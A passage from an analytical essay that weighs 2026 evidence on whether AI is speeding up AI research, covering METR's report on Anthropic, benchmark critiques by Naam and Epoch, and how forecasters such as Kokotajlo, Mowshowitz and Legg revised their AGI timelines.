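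People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed its trials with open-source programmers, who did some tasks with AI and some without. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later trial that included some of the same programmers, AI reduced their time by an estimated 18%, with an uncertainty range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. The true gain may be larger, because the trial missed some of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. By contrast, respondents to a METR (2026) survey thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

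In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its assessment of the risks of automated research. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and said the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Four METR researchers then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and published their report on 5 November. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes it at length (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI improving AI with little or no human help). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's index of benchmark scores, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

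METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the current speed-up. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, but called that figure very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and seldom worked alone. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These answers came from informal polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. The company as a whole was only about twice as fast, so if the answers were right, AI must have been speeding up parts of the work that were seldom the bottleneck.

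Outsiders can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. His statement is reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. That makes it less likely that Anthropic was exaggerating for publicity.

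Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the comparison period. The report is therefore decent evidence that AI progress is speeding up on tasks with a checkable reward, but it provides little evidence about common sense.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern across the industry. Progress accelerated on three of its four measures of AI capability around the time reasoning models appeared. It did not accelerate on the fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers may not have focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. If the acceleration depends on what developers train for, mathematics should benefit, but everyday reasoning may not.

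Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks benchmarks overstate what AI can do, even in AI research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released about real tasks inside the companies. AI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on benchmarks implied that it could do the same on tasks of about nine hours and six hours respectively, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

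A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so AI would close it in 20 months if task length doubled every four months. Naam's more important claim is therefore about speed. He finds that the real figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the faster progress. Training compute is only one of those inputs, so this doesn't directly contradict METR, but it makes the 80% share for AI harder to accept.

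Naam's claim about short tasks and METR's claim about a doubled pace could both be right. An assistant that reliably does 16-minute tasks can save a researcher a lot of time if the researcher plans the work and catches the failures. Such an assistant can't replace the researcher, but METR didn't claim that it could.

None of these studies separates mathematical ability from programming ability. Anthropic's acceleration happened before the Riemann proof, so the proof can't have caused it. More likely, the same training made Claude better at both mathematics and AI research. To find out whether mathematical ability matters by itself, a laboratory could compare the progress of researchers using two models that are equally good at programming but unequal at mathematics. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

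### Who changed their forecasts

The largest revisions came before the Riemann proof and had little to do with mathematics. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI had improved at programming faster than the group expected. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the group published a new update in which they all said a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

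Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. This is roughly what a doubled pace implies if AI accounts for 80% of it (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). But METR's own range for the pace, 1.3 to 3 times, would put AI's effect between 1.2 and 2.4 times even if the 80% were exact, and the revision would look hasty at the lower end.

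Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, became more alarmed in the same weeks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The magazine notes that the most alarmed people belong to a small circle, and that most of its members still expect the worst dangers in a few years, not months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of them were reacting to the same report, and few could see its redacted pages.

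Mowshowitz changed his mind less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He thinks many people were belatedly accepting what the companies had been saying for months.

Legg's revision had more to do with science and mathematics. He had long given a 50% chance that minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, would arrive by 2028. He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Inc. Russia reports that he raised his 2028 estimate to 65% after November's results. Besides the Riemann proof, these included a new approach to quantum gravity that GPT-6 Astra helped develop. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) dates the change to 25 November and says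 physicists still dispute the gravity paper.

Legg's increase from 50% to 65% almost doubles the odds, from 1:1 to about 1.9:1. That is reasonable if he thinks scientific and everyday abilities share a cause. It is harder to justify if minimal AGI now depends mostly on the weaknesses his test is designed to find, since a system can get better at mathematics and still fail the car wash question.

OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. LeCun and Marcus remained sceptical. LeCun's reply to Musk contained no date, so it's hard to say what would count against it. Marcus's claim about Trump's second term can be checked in January 2029, if he and his opponents have agreed on a definition of general AI by then.
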